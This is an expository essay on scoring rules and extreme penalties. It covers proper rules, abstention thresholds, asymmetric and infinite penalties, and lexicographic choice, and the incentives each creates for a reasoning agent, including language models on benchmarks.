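# What scoring rules with one catastrophic error elicit from a reasoning agent

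## What is a scoring rule, and when is it extreme?

A scoring rule is a function that turns a report and the actual outcome into a score. For example, if a weather forecaster gives rain tomorrow a probability of 70%, the rule scores that forecast according to whether it rains. An exam that awards a point for a right answer and deducts a quarter of a point for a wrong one also uses a scoring rule. So does a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions that developers use to compare language models. Meteorologists grade forecasts with scoring rules, and economists use them to find out what people believe.

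Most scoring rules penalize errors by degree. Some errors seem too serious for that, such as recommending a fatal drug dose or saying that a failing dam is safe. One natural response is to make the penalty for such an error enormous or infinite, or to forbid the error absolutely. A reasoning agent's report then depends on the exact form of the rule, how sure the agent is, and whether it may decline to answer.

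### Credence and calibration

An agent's credence is the probability it assigns to a statement being true or to its answer being correct. By the usual convention, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone who is 80% confident that a possibility holds has a credence of 0.8 in it.

Credences are calibrated when they match frequencies, so that answers held at 90% are right 90% of the time. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) gives an early check of calibration, comparing 85 rain forecasts with the weather that followed. When the forecasters put the probability of rain at 80% or more, it rained only about half the time. They could tell wetter days from drier ones, but the probabilities they gave were too high.

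Calibration differs from honesty. Those forecasters may have reported exactly what they believed, in which case they were honest but badly calibrated. A scoring rule can give an agent a reason to report its credence truthfully, but it can't immediately make that credence accurate.

### Reporting a probability

Glenn Brier worked at the U.S. Weather Bureau, and his worry was that forecasters would study the scoring system instead of the sky. A forecaster who knows the system may end up "hedging" or "playing the system", and so forecast something other than what he expects. Brier wanted a score that left no room for this. For an event that either happens or doesn't, let r be the reported probability, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. With the sign set so that higher is better, the quadratic or Brier rule is:

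Score = −(r − y)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and a certain but false one scores −1. (Brier's original version counts the gap once for rain and once for no rain, and treats lower as better, so it runs from 0 to 2.)

An agent with credence p that reports r has an expected score of −p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r², which rearranges to −(r − p)² − p(1 − p). The agent controls only r, so it maximizes its expected score by reporting r = p, which makes the first term zero. For example, an agent with credence 0.7 expects −0.21 if it reports 0.7 and −0.30 if it claims certainty. Brier likewise criticized forecasters who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

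A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true credence maximises the expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the idea, in 1956. It defines the score as a penalty to minimise, while *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines it as a reward to maximise, so the two definitions differ only in sign.

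A small change can make a proper rule improper. Suppose the designer deducts the plain distance between r and y instead of its square. An agent with credence 0.7 then expects −0.42 from honestly reporting 0.7 and −0.30 from reporting 1, so the rule elicits a report of certainty from an agent that isn't certain. A rule "elicits" a report if that report has the highest expected score, given the agent's credence. This describes the incentives of an agent that cares only about its expected score. Whether people or language models respond this way is an empirical question.

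The other standard rule is the logarithmic one, which I. J. Good proposed in 1952. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what actually happened:

Score = ln(r) if the event happens, and ln(1 − r) if it does not

The logarithmic rule is also strictly proper, but it behaves very differently from the Brier rule near certainty. If an agent reports 0.98 and the event doesn't happen, the Brier score is −0.96 and the logarithmic score is about −3.9. For a report of 0.999, the scores are −0.998 and about −6.9, and for a report of exactly 1, they are −1 and minus infinity. Many other rules are proper, including some that weigh errors in one direction more heavily.

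### Answering or abstaining

Agents are often asked for a single answer instead of a probability. A doctor is asked to name a diagnosis, or a language model is asked for the year of a treaty, and each can express doubt only by abstaining, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". The simplest scoring rule for this kind of report gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer, where L is the error penalty.

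Let p be the agent's credence that its best answer is correct. It gains 1 point with probability p and loses L points with probability 1 − p, so answering has an expected score of

p − (1 − p)L

Abstaining scores 0, so answering is better when p > (1 − p)L, or equivalently when p > L/(1 + L). At the break-even threshold, t = L/(1 + L), answering and abstaining have the same expected score.

Take an agent that is 98% sure of its answer:

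| Error penalty L | Break-even threshold t | Expected score from answering at 98% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.98 | answer |
| 1 | 0.50 | +0.96 | answer |
| 9 | 0.90 | +0.80 | answer |
| 49 | 0.98 | 0 | either |
| 99 | 0.99 | −1.00 | abstain |
| 999 | 0.999 | −19.00 | abstain |

With no penalty, any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. With a penalty of L = 9, the agent should answer, because its expected score is +0.80. With L = 99 and the same knowledge, its expected score from answering is −1.00, so it should say "I don't know".

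The threshold rule goes back to the engineer C. K. Chow. The standard reference is Chow (1970), *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, which covers pattern-recognition systems that may reject a case instead of classifying it. Chow had already derived the best rule for a fixed abstention loss in 1957, according to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019). Researchers usually state the rule in losses instead of points. The system should abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from rejecting (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021, *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*). If the loss is 1 for an error, 0 for a correct answer and c for abstaining, the system should answer only when p is above 1 − c.

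The two versions are the same rule. Compared with a correct answer, abstaining loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1 + L. Dividing by 1 + L makes the loss 1 for an error and c = 1/(1 + L) for an abstention, so the threshold 1 − c is again L/(1 + L). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies this threshold to language models and proposes writing it into benchmark questions, so that the model is given the penalty (a stated rule).

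Only the ratio of loss to gain affects the incentive, so the size of the numbers can mislead. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) awards 1 − t points for a correct answer and −t for a wrong one, where t is the threshold. At a threshold of 0.99, a correct answer gains 0.01 and a wrong one loses 0.99. Neither number looks catastrophic, but the incentive is the same as if a correct answer gained 1 and a wrong one lost 99.

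An observer also learns much less from an answer than from a probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the case of c = 0.2, where the system answers whenever its probability of being right is above 0.8. The decision is the same whether that probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96. Seeing the system answer or abstain tells an observer only whether its probability was above the threshold. At L = 99, "I don't know" could come from an agent that is 98% sure or from one that has no idea.

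All of this assumes that the agent's probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) stresses that Chow's rule gives the best trade-off only if the probabilities are exactly known, which in practice they aren't. Suppose an agent is 98% sure of each answer in some group but is right only 90% of the time. At L = 19 it expects +0.60 per answer but averages −1.00. The gap between expected and actual score is the error in the credence multiplied by 1 + L, so slight overconfidence that hardly matters on an ordinary exam can cause heavy losses when the penalty is large.

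### Coverage and selective risk

Two numbers describe the performance of an agent that may abstain: coverage, the share of questions it answers, and selective risk, the share of its answers that are wrong. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, call the relation between them the risk-coverage trade-off, since an agent can usually lower its risk by answering fewer questions.

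Suppose an agent faces ten questions. It gets seven right and one wrong, and abstains on the other two. Its coverage is 80%, because it answered eight of the ten. Its selective risk is one in eight, or 12.5%, because abstentions don't count. With L = 3, it scores 7 − 3 = 4 points. With L = 9, it scores 7 − 9 = −2, which is worse than the always-abstain baseline, the score of an agent that answers nothing. That baseline is 0 when abstaining earns 0.

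In general, the average score per question is coverage × [1 − (1 + L) × selective risk]. It is positive only if selective risk is below 1/(1 + L), which at L = 9 means fewer than one wrong answer in ten. If the agent had answered only the five questions it was most sure of (50% coverage) and got them all right, it would have scored 5 points under any penalty.

Neither selective risk nor coverage means much alone. El-Yaniv and Wiener point out that a system can reach zero risk simply by rejecting every case. (Under other definitions, selective risk is undefined at zero coverage because the system has given no answers.) A report that a system "made no errors" is therefore uninformative until the reader knows how often the system answered.

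### Four forms of extreme penalty

People use "extreme" for several kinds of rule that have quite different effects.

The mildest extreme rule has a large but finite penalty, L, which may be 99 or a million. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on his work with Kalai, Vempala describes the score for a wrong answer as "as negative as you want". However large L becomes, the confidence threshold for answering stays below 1. If L is a million, the agent should still answer when it puts its chance of error below about one in a million. Enough correct answers can also make up for a mistake.

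Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty is infinite if a forecaster "is totally certain but guesses wrong" (*Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, 2018). Every report short of certainty has a finite score, so an agent that has a credence of 0.98 and reports 0.98 never risks an infinite loss.

Making the penalty L infinite for any wrong answer is far harsher, because an agent can no longer avoid an infinite loss by reporting less confidence. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of an infinite loss is an infinite expected loss, so at every credence below 1, answering has an expected score of minus infinity and abstaining, which scores 0, is better.

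A lexicographic rule compares options on the worst error first and considers everything else only in an exact tie, so it assigns no numerical penalty to the catastrophic error. It differs from an infinite penalty when an agent can't abstain and must choose, for example, between a treatment with a 1% chance of killing the patient and one with a 40% chance. Under an infinite penalty, both treatments have an expected score of minus infinity, so the expected scores give no reason to prefer either. A lexicographic rule that compares the probability of death first picks the 1% treatment. It would also pick a 1% risk over a 1.0001% risk, whatever the other treatment's advantages.

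### Four things an agent might do

An agent under one of these rules might report its belief honestly, as an expected-score maximiser does under the Brier and logarithmic rules. It might claim certainty it lacks, which the plain-distance rule rewards. Or it might decline to answer, like the agent that is 98% sure and faces a penalty of 99.

The agent might also distort its report without going to either extreme. A forecaster who thinks the chance of a flood is 10% may publish 50%, because a missed flood would be far worse for her than a false alarm. This can be harder to detect than an abstention, because a published 50% looks the same whether or not she believes it. Only a long record of forecasts and floods would show that her numbers run high, and even then we couldn't tell whether she reported more than she believed or was miscalibrated.

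## Can a lopsided penalty still draw out honest probabilities?

Suppose an agency scores its forecasters with the Brier rule. After a flood that nobody predicted, the director decides that misses should count for more, and multiplies the loss by some factor k whenever a flood happens. (A loss is a score with its sign reversed, so smaller is better.) This change makes the rule improper, which means a forecaster can sometimes expect a smaller loss by publishing a probability she doesn't believe. If she puts the chance of a flood at 10%, for example, her best choice may be to publish 50%. Other rules punish misses just as heavily and still make honesty the best policy, so the problem is the way the director added the extra penalty.

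### Multiplying the loss on one outcome

An agent with credence p that reports r now has an expected loss of

k·p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

This is smallest where its derivative is zero, at kp(1 − r) = (1 − p)r, or equivalently

r/(1 − r) = k × p/(1 − p)

The agent's best report r has k times the odds of its credence p, where odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The logarithmic rule, with an expected loss of −k·p ln(r) − (1 − p) ln(1 − r), gives the same result. So does every other strictly proper rule, because multiplying the loss when the event happens by k gives the agent the same incentives as it would have under the original rule with a credence of kp/(kp + 1 − p).

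| Credence | Best report, k = 10 | Best report, k = 100 | Best report, k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 50.3% | 99.0% |
| 10% | 52.6% | 91.7% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 90.9% | 99.0% | 99.99% |

With k = 100, an agent that thinks the event has a 1% chance does best by reporting about 50%. The flood forecaster who believes the chance is 10% but reports 50% is responding to k = 9. As k grows without limit, the best report approaches 100% for every credence above zero, so a forecaster who thinks a flood very unlikely and one who fully expects it publish almost the same number.

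The inflated number is still useful for deciding whether to act. It is above 50% exactly when kp is greater than 1 − p, which is when someone who loses k times as much from a missed flood as from a false alarm should act. A dam operator with those losses could open the gates whenever the forecast passes 50%. But an insurer who treated the same forecast as the probability of a flood would badly overprice its policies.

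If k is finite and the reader knows it, the reader can undo the distortion by dividing the reported odds by k:

p = r/(r + k(1 − r))

This works only if the agent actually optimized against that k and reports enough digits. At k = 10,000 with forecasts rounded to whole percentages, every credence above about 2% is reported as "100%", and no formula can recover the original values.

The director could also build the correction into the rule. The forecaster reports r, the agency converts it to kr/(kr + 1 − r), and the k-weighted Brier rule scores the converted number. Because the conversion already inflates her report, the forecaster minimizes her expected loss by reporting her actual credence. With k = 100 and a credence of 1%, her expected loss is 0.50 if she reports 1%, 0.97 if she reports 50% and 1.00 if she reports 0%. The largest loss for a miss is still 100 times the largest loss for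 a false alarm.

### Savage's curve

Leonard Savage (1971) described a general recipe for proper rules. It starts with any convex curve, one that bends upward like a bowl, over the credences from 0 to 1. When the agent reports r, its score depends on the straight line that touches the curve at r. The score is the height of that line at 1 if the event happens and at 0 if it doesn't.

For an agent with credence p, the expected score is the average of those two heights with weights p and 1 − p, which is the height of the line at p. A convex curve never falls below a line that touches it, so no such line is higher at p than the curve. The line that touches the curve at p reaches that height, and the agent selects that line by reporting p.

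The bowl for the Brier rule is p² − p, with a lowest point of −0.25. The bowl for the logarithmic rule, p ln(p) + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), is deeper and has vertical sides at 0 and 1. In *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals*, Waggoner (2021) credits McCarthy, Savage and Schervish with the result that the proper rules are exactly the rules that arise in this way. He rigorously extends the result to vertical lines, which correspond to scores of minus infinity.

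The curve that plots an honest agent's expected score against its credence p must be convex. Otherwise, as *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2021) explains, an expert could lower her expected reward by gathering more evidence. The curve needn't be symmetric, so a designer can make one side as steep as she likes.

### Schervish's crowd of decisions

Savage's recipe guarantees honesty but doesn't show a designer which curve suits which losses. Mark Schervish (1989) linked the two. For example, one flood forecast may serve many people, each of whom has a threshold θ and acts, perhaps by moving cattle or closing a road, if the published probability is above it. If a false alarm carries a loss of θ for a person and a missed flood carries a loss of 1 − θ, acting is worthwhile exactly when the chance of a flood is above θ. For someone with a threshold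 of 1%, a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

Schervish showed that, apart from some technical exceptions, every proper rule is a weighted sum of the losses of such a crowd, with a weight for each threshold. The Brier rule weights all thresholds equally, as Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues explain in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), while the logarithmic rule's weight is proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)). With costs on the scale above, the Brier weight is 2 at every threshold, and the logarithmic weight is exactly 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which is 4 at a threshold of 50%, about 101 at 1% or 99%, and about 1,001 at 0.1% or 99.9%.

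The crowd also makes it easy to see why honest reporting minimizes expected loss. If the forecaster believes p but publishes a higher number r, the only people whose decisions change are those with a threshold θ between p and r. They act when they shouldn't, and each of them adds θ − p to the expected loss. Adding up these losses with the Brier weight gives (r − p)², the Brier penalty for misreporting.

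This also explains the director's error. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that Schervish's result assumes "that thresholds are set optimally for the associated costs". The director multiplied the cost of everyone's misses by k but left their thresholds unchanged. Those thresholds are now too high for the new costs, and the forecaster compensates by inflating the forecast.

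The safe way to penalize misses heavily is to move weight towards low thresholds. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) does this for models that predict clinical risk, using an asymmetric weight over thresholds. If missing a disease is roughly 99 times as bad as ordering a needless test, a designer can put most of the weight around a threshold of 1%. The rule then penalizes small errors near 1% heavily, but the agent still does best by reporting its credence.

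The same distinction matters when someone forecasts a quantity, such as the height of a river, instead of a yes/no event. A common loss for such forecasts, the continuous ranked probability loss, adds up Brier losses for the questions "will the river stay below 3 metres?", "below 4 metres?" and so on. A designer can give extra weight to the higher levels and keep this loss proper. But Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) report in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* that simple weighting schemes that emphasize certain events make the logarithmic loss improper.

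### All the weight at one threshold

A designer who knows exactly how bad the catastrophic error is may want to put all the weight at the matching threshold, t. Suppose she first spreads the weight evenly between 98.5% and 99.5%. An agent with a credence of 70% can then report 95% without changing its score, because no threshold with any weight lies between the two numbers. The exact number reported affects the score only within the band.

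As the band narrows to a point, the score comes to depend only on whether the report is above t. The rule is still proper but no longer strictly proper because, as Dimitriadis and colleagues note, it can't distinguish between forecasts on the same side of the threshold. With t at 99%, an agent that is 99.5% sure has the same expected score whether it reports 99.1%, 99.5% or 100%. *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013) describes such a spike of weight as a single application with one accept-or-reject decision. According to *Composite Binary Losses* (2009), a spike at one-half gives the ordinary count of misclassified cases.

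That paper also ties the weight at each threshold to the curvature of Savage's bowl. A single spike of weight at t therefore turns the bowl into two straight lines that meet in a sharp corner at t, and every report on one side of t selects the same line.

A rule that lets the agent answer or abstain, with a penalty L for wrong answers, is of this kind. Its spike is at the break-even threshold, which is 99% when L = 99.

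The designer can restore strict propriety by leaving a little weight everywhere else, but the incentive may be too weak to matter. If she mixes in a Brier rule at one-hundredth of its usual strength, an agent that believes 70% and reports 95% lowers its expected score by only 0.0006 points. An ideal agent would still report 70%, but it is doubtful that a less than ideal one would.

### Winkler's asymmetric rules

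Robert Winkler wanted lopsided rules for a different reason. In *Evaluating Probabilities*, Winkler (1994) observed that the rules in use were all symmetric, in the sense that a perfectly calibrated forecaster has the lowest expected score at a probability of one-half. This makes scores hard to compare between places with different rates of rain, for example. A forecaster who knows only that it rains on 5% of days, and so reports 5% every day, averages −0.0475 under the Brier rule. A forecaster with equally little skill averages −0.25 in a place where it rains on half the days.

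Winkler's family of rules moves the low point from one-half to a baseline c, such as the local frequency of rain. The quadratic version takes the forecaster's improvement in Brier score over someone who always reports c, then divides it by (1 − c)² if the forecaster's report is at or above c, and by c² if it is below. A forecast of c always scores 0, and a perfect forecast scores 1.

The penalties can be very unequal. With a baseline of 5%, a forecaster who declares rain impossible and is wrong scores −39, while one who declares rain certain and is wrong scores only −1.1. Honest reporting still gives the highest expected score. A forecaster whose credence in rain is 1% expects a score of 0.64 from reporting 1%, 0.60 from declaring rain impossible, and 0 from reporting the baseline.

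Winkler applied a quadratic rule from this family to a large set of precipitation forecasts from the U.S. National Weather Service. He wanted to measure the forecasters' skill, so the asymmetry in his rule reflects how often it rains, not how much damage rain does. But a proper rule can still penalize one error dozens of times more than the opposite error, as the score of −39 shows.

### Hidden asymmetry in ordinary rules

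Rules that look even-handed may also treat errors unequally. Propriety guarantees that the true probabilities have the best expected score, but it doesn't settle how to rank wrong forecasts. Buchweitz and colleagues studied this for forecasts of whole distributions. Suppose a quantity follows a normal distribution and the forecaster gets the mean right but the variance wrong. If her variance is twice the true one, her expected logarithmic loss is 0.097 higher than for a perfect forecast. If it is half the true one, the loss is 0.153 higher. The logarithmic loss thus favours the forecast that is too wide, while the CRP loss favours the one that is too narrow. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) had also found that the logarithmic rule prefers the less informative of two comparable wrong forecasts. For some families of distributions, however, the logarithmic loss favours the forecast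 that is too narrow.

The effect is visible in real rankings. Buchweitz and colleagues ranked ten leading forecasters of weekly Covid-19 deaths in U.S. states under the logarithmic loss and the CRP loss. The four with the widest forecasts each ranked at least as high under the logarithmic loss, and two places higher on average. The four with the narrowest forecasts showed the reverse pattern, ranking 1.75 places lower on average under the logarithmic loss. Retail sales forecasts from the M5 competition showed the same tendency.

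They also show that such asymmetries can make hedging worthwhile. Suppose a forecaster knows the past distribution exactly but suspects that its spread is about to change, and is equally likely to grow or shrink by a given factor. For many common distributions, including the normal, she can lower her expected logarithmic loss by publishing a forecast wider than the past distribution.

This is consistent with propriety. If she knew how likely each change was, her best forecast would be the average of the possible distributions, and no hedge could beat it. Hedging helps because she has restricted herself to a family of forecasts that can't express her doubt about the spread, so it wouldn't help an agent that reports all of its uncertainty.

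### Why an infinite penalty can be harmless

The logarithmic rule has the harshest penalty of any common proper rule, but it doesn't push an unsure agent to claim certainty or decline to answer. An agent with a credence of 0.98 has an expected score of −0.098 if it reports 0.98, −0.139 if it reports 0.999, and minus infinity if it reports 0 or 1.

The penalty grows without limit, but slowly. Moving from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the loss if the agent is wrong, and each further nine adds another 2.3. An honest agent adds a nine only when its chance of being wrong has fallen tenfold. The chance of error multiplied by the loss from error therefore falls from 0.046 at 99% to 0.0069 at 99.9% and 0.000014 at 99.9999%. The infinite penalty never dominates an honest agent's calculation, whereas it would if every wrong answer incurred it.

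Whether an agent does better by abstaining depends on how the designer scores abstention. Logarithmic and Brier scores are never above zero in their raw form, so an agent that may abstain for 0 points would do so whenever it was less than certain. The designer can fix this by giving abstention the same score as a report of complete ignorance, which for a yes/no event is a report of 50%. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, rescales the rules so that perfect knowledge earns the maximum and ignorance earns 0. With a maximum of 1, the agent that is 98% sure then expects 0.86 from an honest report under the logarithmic rule. An honest report has a higher expected score than abstaining at every credence except 50%, where the two are equal.

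In fact a designer could add an infinite fine for false certainty to the Brier rule without harming honesty, because an agent with any doubt at all would never report certainty anyway. (*Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) excludes rules that jump to infinity at the endpoints from its version of Schervish's result, so such a fine isn't a weight on any threshold.)

Actual forecasters sometimes incur the infinite loss. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared daily solar flare forecasts for 2016 and 2017. The forecast from the Korean Space Weather Agency had an infinite average logarithmic loss, which means that at least once it gave zero probability to what then happened. One such error is enough to make the average infinite, however good the other forecasts are. Under the Brier rule, the agency did slightly better than Trinity College Dublin, with a loss of 0.184 against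 0.193.

### Selten's objection

The economist Reinhard Selten found the value judgment implied by the logarithmic rule unacceptable. In a passage that Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, he complained that the rule makes it "an unforgivable sin" to call an extremely improbable event impossible, and that it requires us to take small differences between small probabilities very seriously.

If an agent reports 99.9% when the true probability is 99%, its expected loss rises by about 0.0141 under the logarithmic rule and by 0.000081 under the Brier rule. Because the two rules have different scales, it is fairer to compare how each rule treats errors of the same size at different probabilities. Reporting 50.9% for a true 50% raises the expected logarithmic loss by only 0.00016. The error near certainty therefore raises expected loss about 87 times as much as the error near 50% under the logarithmic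 rule, but by the same amount under the Brier rule.

Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, derived the quadratic Brier rule from four requirements. Three are fairly uncontroversial. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* lists them as being strictly proper, giving the same score when the options are reordered, and giving the same score when an option that can't occur is added. The fourth, which Selten called neutrality, is the most restrictive. It requires the expected loss from reporting r when the truth is p to equal the loss from reporting p when the truth is r. The logarithmic rule violates this, because reporting 99% when the truth is 99.9% adds only 0.0067 to the expected penalty, less than half of what the opposite mistake adds.

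Defenders of the logarithmic rule reply that 99% and 99.9% differ tenfold in the chance of being wrong. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the rule for a principal who cares about telling very low probabilities from extremely low ones, because it gives the expert a reason to think carefully about them. Selten's neutrality is also hard to justify when overconfidence does more harm than underconfidence.

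Another defence of the logarithmic rule is its locality. When there are more than two possible outcomes, it is the only proper rule whose score depends solely on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, proves this without the smoothness assumption in the original result and uses it to build new arguments for the rule. Bickel shows why locality matters in practice, using five years of Stanford exams in which 1,030 students gave probabilities to four possible answers per question. Under the quadratic rule, some students would have scored no better than classmates who gave the right answer a lower probability, and on one question this would have involved 28% of the class. He also calculates that risk aversion usually distorts reports less under the logarithmic rule, despite the infinite penalty. But locality doesn't help choose a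 rule for yes/no events, because the probability of one outcome fixes the probability of the other.

Schervish's crowd suggests how to choose between the logarithmic and Brier rules in the yes/no case. The logarithmic rule is appropriate if important decisions have thresholds such as 99.5%, so that reports of 99% and 99.9% lead to different actions. A rain forecast may inform hardly any such decisions, in which case Selten's complaint is fair. For a dam, where a 1% and a 0.1% chance of collapse call for different responses, the Brier rule gives the agent too little reason to get the number right.

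### Clipping the logarithmic rule

Experimenters can't collect an infinite fine, so they often cap it. In a 1971 experiment, Winkler penalized probabilities below 0.001 as if they were 0.001, according to Decision Science News' *Score with scoring rules* (2009). This limits the loss to 6.9, but the effect on incentives depends on how the experimenter applies the cap.

Suppose he caps only the penalty. An agent that reports 100% loses 6.9 if it is wrong, the same as if it had reported 99.9%, and loses nothing if it is right. Claiming certainty is therefore always better than reporting 99.9%. The expected loss from claiming certainty is 6.9 × (1 − p), which is less than the expected loss from an honest report once p is above about 99.73%. At a credence of 99.8%, for instance, the expected loss is 0.0138 for claiming certainty and 0.0144 for reporting honestly. The cap therefore makes the rule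 improper, but only agents that are already nearly sure do better by claiming certainty than by reporting honestly.

The alternative is to clip the whole report, so that 100% counts as 99.9% whether the agent is right or wrong. Giovanni Ciriani, who was working with a group of forecasters, describes a version of this in a comment on the same post. He reads a forecast of 0 as 0.5% and scales the other probabilities down to fit. For a yes/no event the rule then stays proper, because an agent that is more than 99.9% sure gains nothing by exaggerating. But in Schervish's terms, clipping removes all the weight from thresholds below 0.1% and above 99.9%, so an agent that puts the chance of a dam failing at one in a thousand and another that puts it at one in a million can submit the same report without expecting a worse score.

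## What does an infinite or absolute penalty ask a rational agent to do?

An infinite penalty does no harm under the logarithmic rule, because an agent with any doubt can avoid it by reporting less than certainty. An agent that can't express doubt in its answer can't avoid the penalty this way, so what it should do depends on whether it may stay silent and whether silence is safe.

### When silence is safe

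If abstaining earns 0 and the error penalty L is infinite, a rational agent abstains whenever its credence is below 1. It could answer only at a credence of exactly 1, if that credence is ever justified.

A finite penalty can have the same effect. Answering beats abstaining only when L is smaller than p/(1 − p), the odds that the answer is right. So if p* is the agent's highest credence in any of its answers, it abstains on everything once L is above

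p*/(1 − p*)

An agent whose highest credence in any answer is 99.9% will answer nothing if the penalty L is above 999, so penalties of 1,000, a billion and infinity all have the same effect on it. The threshold is 9 if its highest credence is 90%, and 999,999 if it is 99.9999%. A designer who doesn't know the agent's highest credence therefore can't predict whether a penalty of 10,000 will make it answer more selectively or stop answering altogether.

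One difference between an infinite penalty and a very large one arises when an agent has no highest credence. If an agent could face an endless series of questions, with credences of 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, it would answer some of them under any finite penalty and none under an infinite one.

An infinite penalty also removes the reward for learning. Suppose an agent is 60% sure of an answer, but an hour of checking would make it 99.99% sure of one answer or another. With a penalty of L = 999, the hour raises its best expected score from 0 to 0.90. With an infinite penalty, its best expected score is 0 whether or not it checks.

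### When silence can also lead to the catastrophe

An agent often can't avoid the risk of a catastrophic error by staying silent. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* (2025) describes a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. Each of three drugs would cure the disease, but they carry a 20%, a 1% and a 0.000001% chance of a fatal reaction. If death scores minus infinity, the three drugs and withholding treatment all have an expected score of minus infinity. An agent that maximizes expected score may then pick any of the four, though the third drug is obviously the best. Smith calls this the problem of permissiveness. An infinite penalty also gives one death the same score as ten.

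Infinite rewards raise the same difficulty. Blaise Pascal argued that if there is any chance that God exists and rewards believers with infinite happiness, then a life of belief has infinite expected value, and any other life has only finite expected value. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, grants every premise and shows that the conclusion still doesn't follow. Someone could toss a coin and take up the religious life only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is infinity, so this plan has the same expected value as outright belief. So does a plan that depends on rolling a six or winning the lottery. Even going for a beer instead has infinite expected value, because the person might still end up a believer. Every action therefore has the same expected value, and Hájek concludes that infinite utilities, used in this way, would make practical reasoning useless.

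The same argument applies to an infinite penalty. Suppose an agent decides to stay silent, but there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that someone will take its "I don't know" as an all-clear for a failing dam. If the disaster scores minus infinity, silence has an expected score of minus infinity, the same as a random guess. So an infinite penalty gives the agent a reason to prefer silence only if silence has exactly zero chance of leading to the catastrophe.

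*Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager* argues in reply that a person whose die comes up against belief can roll again, and has the same reason to do so each time. This reasoning helps an agent that has a perfectly safe option, since it can ignore a coin flip that comes up for answering, but it doesn't help the doctor, who has no safe option.

Another repair adds a tie-breaker. George Schlesinger proposed that when expected values tie at infinity, one should choose the act most likely to win the prize. For the doctor, this means choosing the drug least likely to kill. Hájek finds the principle plausible, but points out that it is an addition to Pascal's argument.

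Hájek also considers replacing plain infinity with the surreal numbers, a system in which infinite quantities such as ω obey ordinary arithmetic. Because 20% of ω is more than 1% of ω, a penalty of ω ranks the drugs correctly. He objects that salvation would no longer be the best thing possible, since 2ω is better than ω. That is a problem for Pascal's theology but an advantage when scoring errors, because two fatal errors should score worse than one. *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* (Bartha 2007) answers the objection to plain infinity with relative utilities, which measure outcomes against one another.

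The simplest fix is to replace the infinite value with a large finite one. Hájek notes that among all the people who will ever live and give God some chance of existing, one has the lowest credence, and a finite reward large enough to persuade that person would persuade the rest. The silencing bound rests on the same reasoning. A penalty of a billion keeps an agent whose highest credence is 99.9% from answering, just as an infinite penalty does. Unlike an infinite penalty, it also lets the agent rank the three drugs, whose expected losses are 200 million, 10 million and 10.

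### Comparing the worst error first

A lexicographic rule restores the ranking without using an enormous number. In Martin Smith's version, each option gets a pair of scores, the first for the catastrophe and the second for everything else. A death scores (−1, 0) and a headache scores (0, −1). The three drugs score (−0.2, 0), (−0.01, 0) and (−0.00000001, 0), so the doctor chooses the third.

The lexicographic rule becomes a problem when the risk is tiny and the benefit is real. Smith imagines a short drive to the pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend, with a one-in-ten-million chance of a fatal accident. Under the rule, the drive is worse than letting the friend suffer, even if the painkillers would cure a million headaches. Similarly, an agent that answers questions under this rule abstains at every credence below 1 if silence carries no risk of the catastrophic error, as it would under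 an infinite penalty. If silence does carry that risk, the agent would spend a year on research to lower the chance of the error from 1% to 0.9999%, provided the delay added no risk.

Two real options rarely carry exactly the same risk, so usefulness rarely affects the choice. An agent could create many ties by rounding its risks to the nearest percent, but it would then treat risks of 0.51% and 1.49% as equal, and refuse any benefit, however large, that meant raising the risk from 1.49% to 1.51%.

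An agent that gives up such trade-offs violates continuity, one of the axioms from which expected utility theory derives numerical utilities. Suppose one outcome is better than a second, which is better than a third. Continuity requires that at some probability, a gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as getting the middle one for sure. For an agent deciding whether to speak, the outcomes from best to worst are a correct answer, silence and the catastrophic error. With L = 99, the gamble is as good as silence when the answer has a 99% chance of being right. That probability is the break-even threshold t, so continuity here requires a threshold between 0 and 1.

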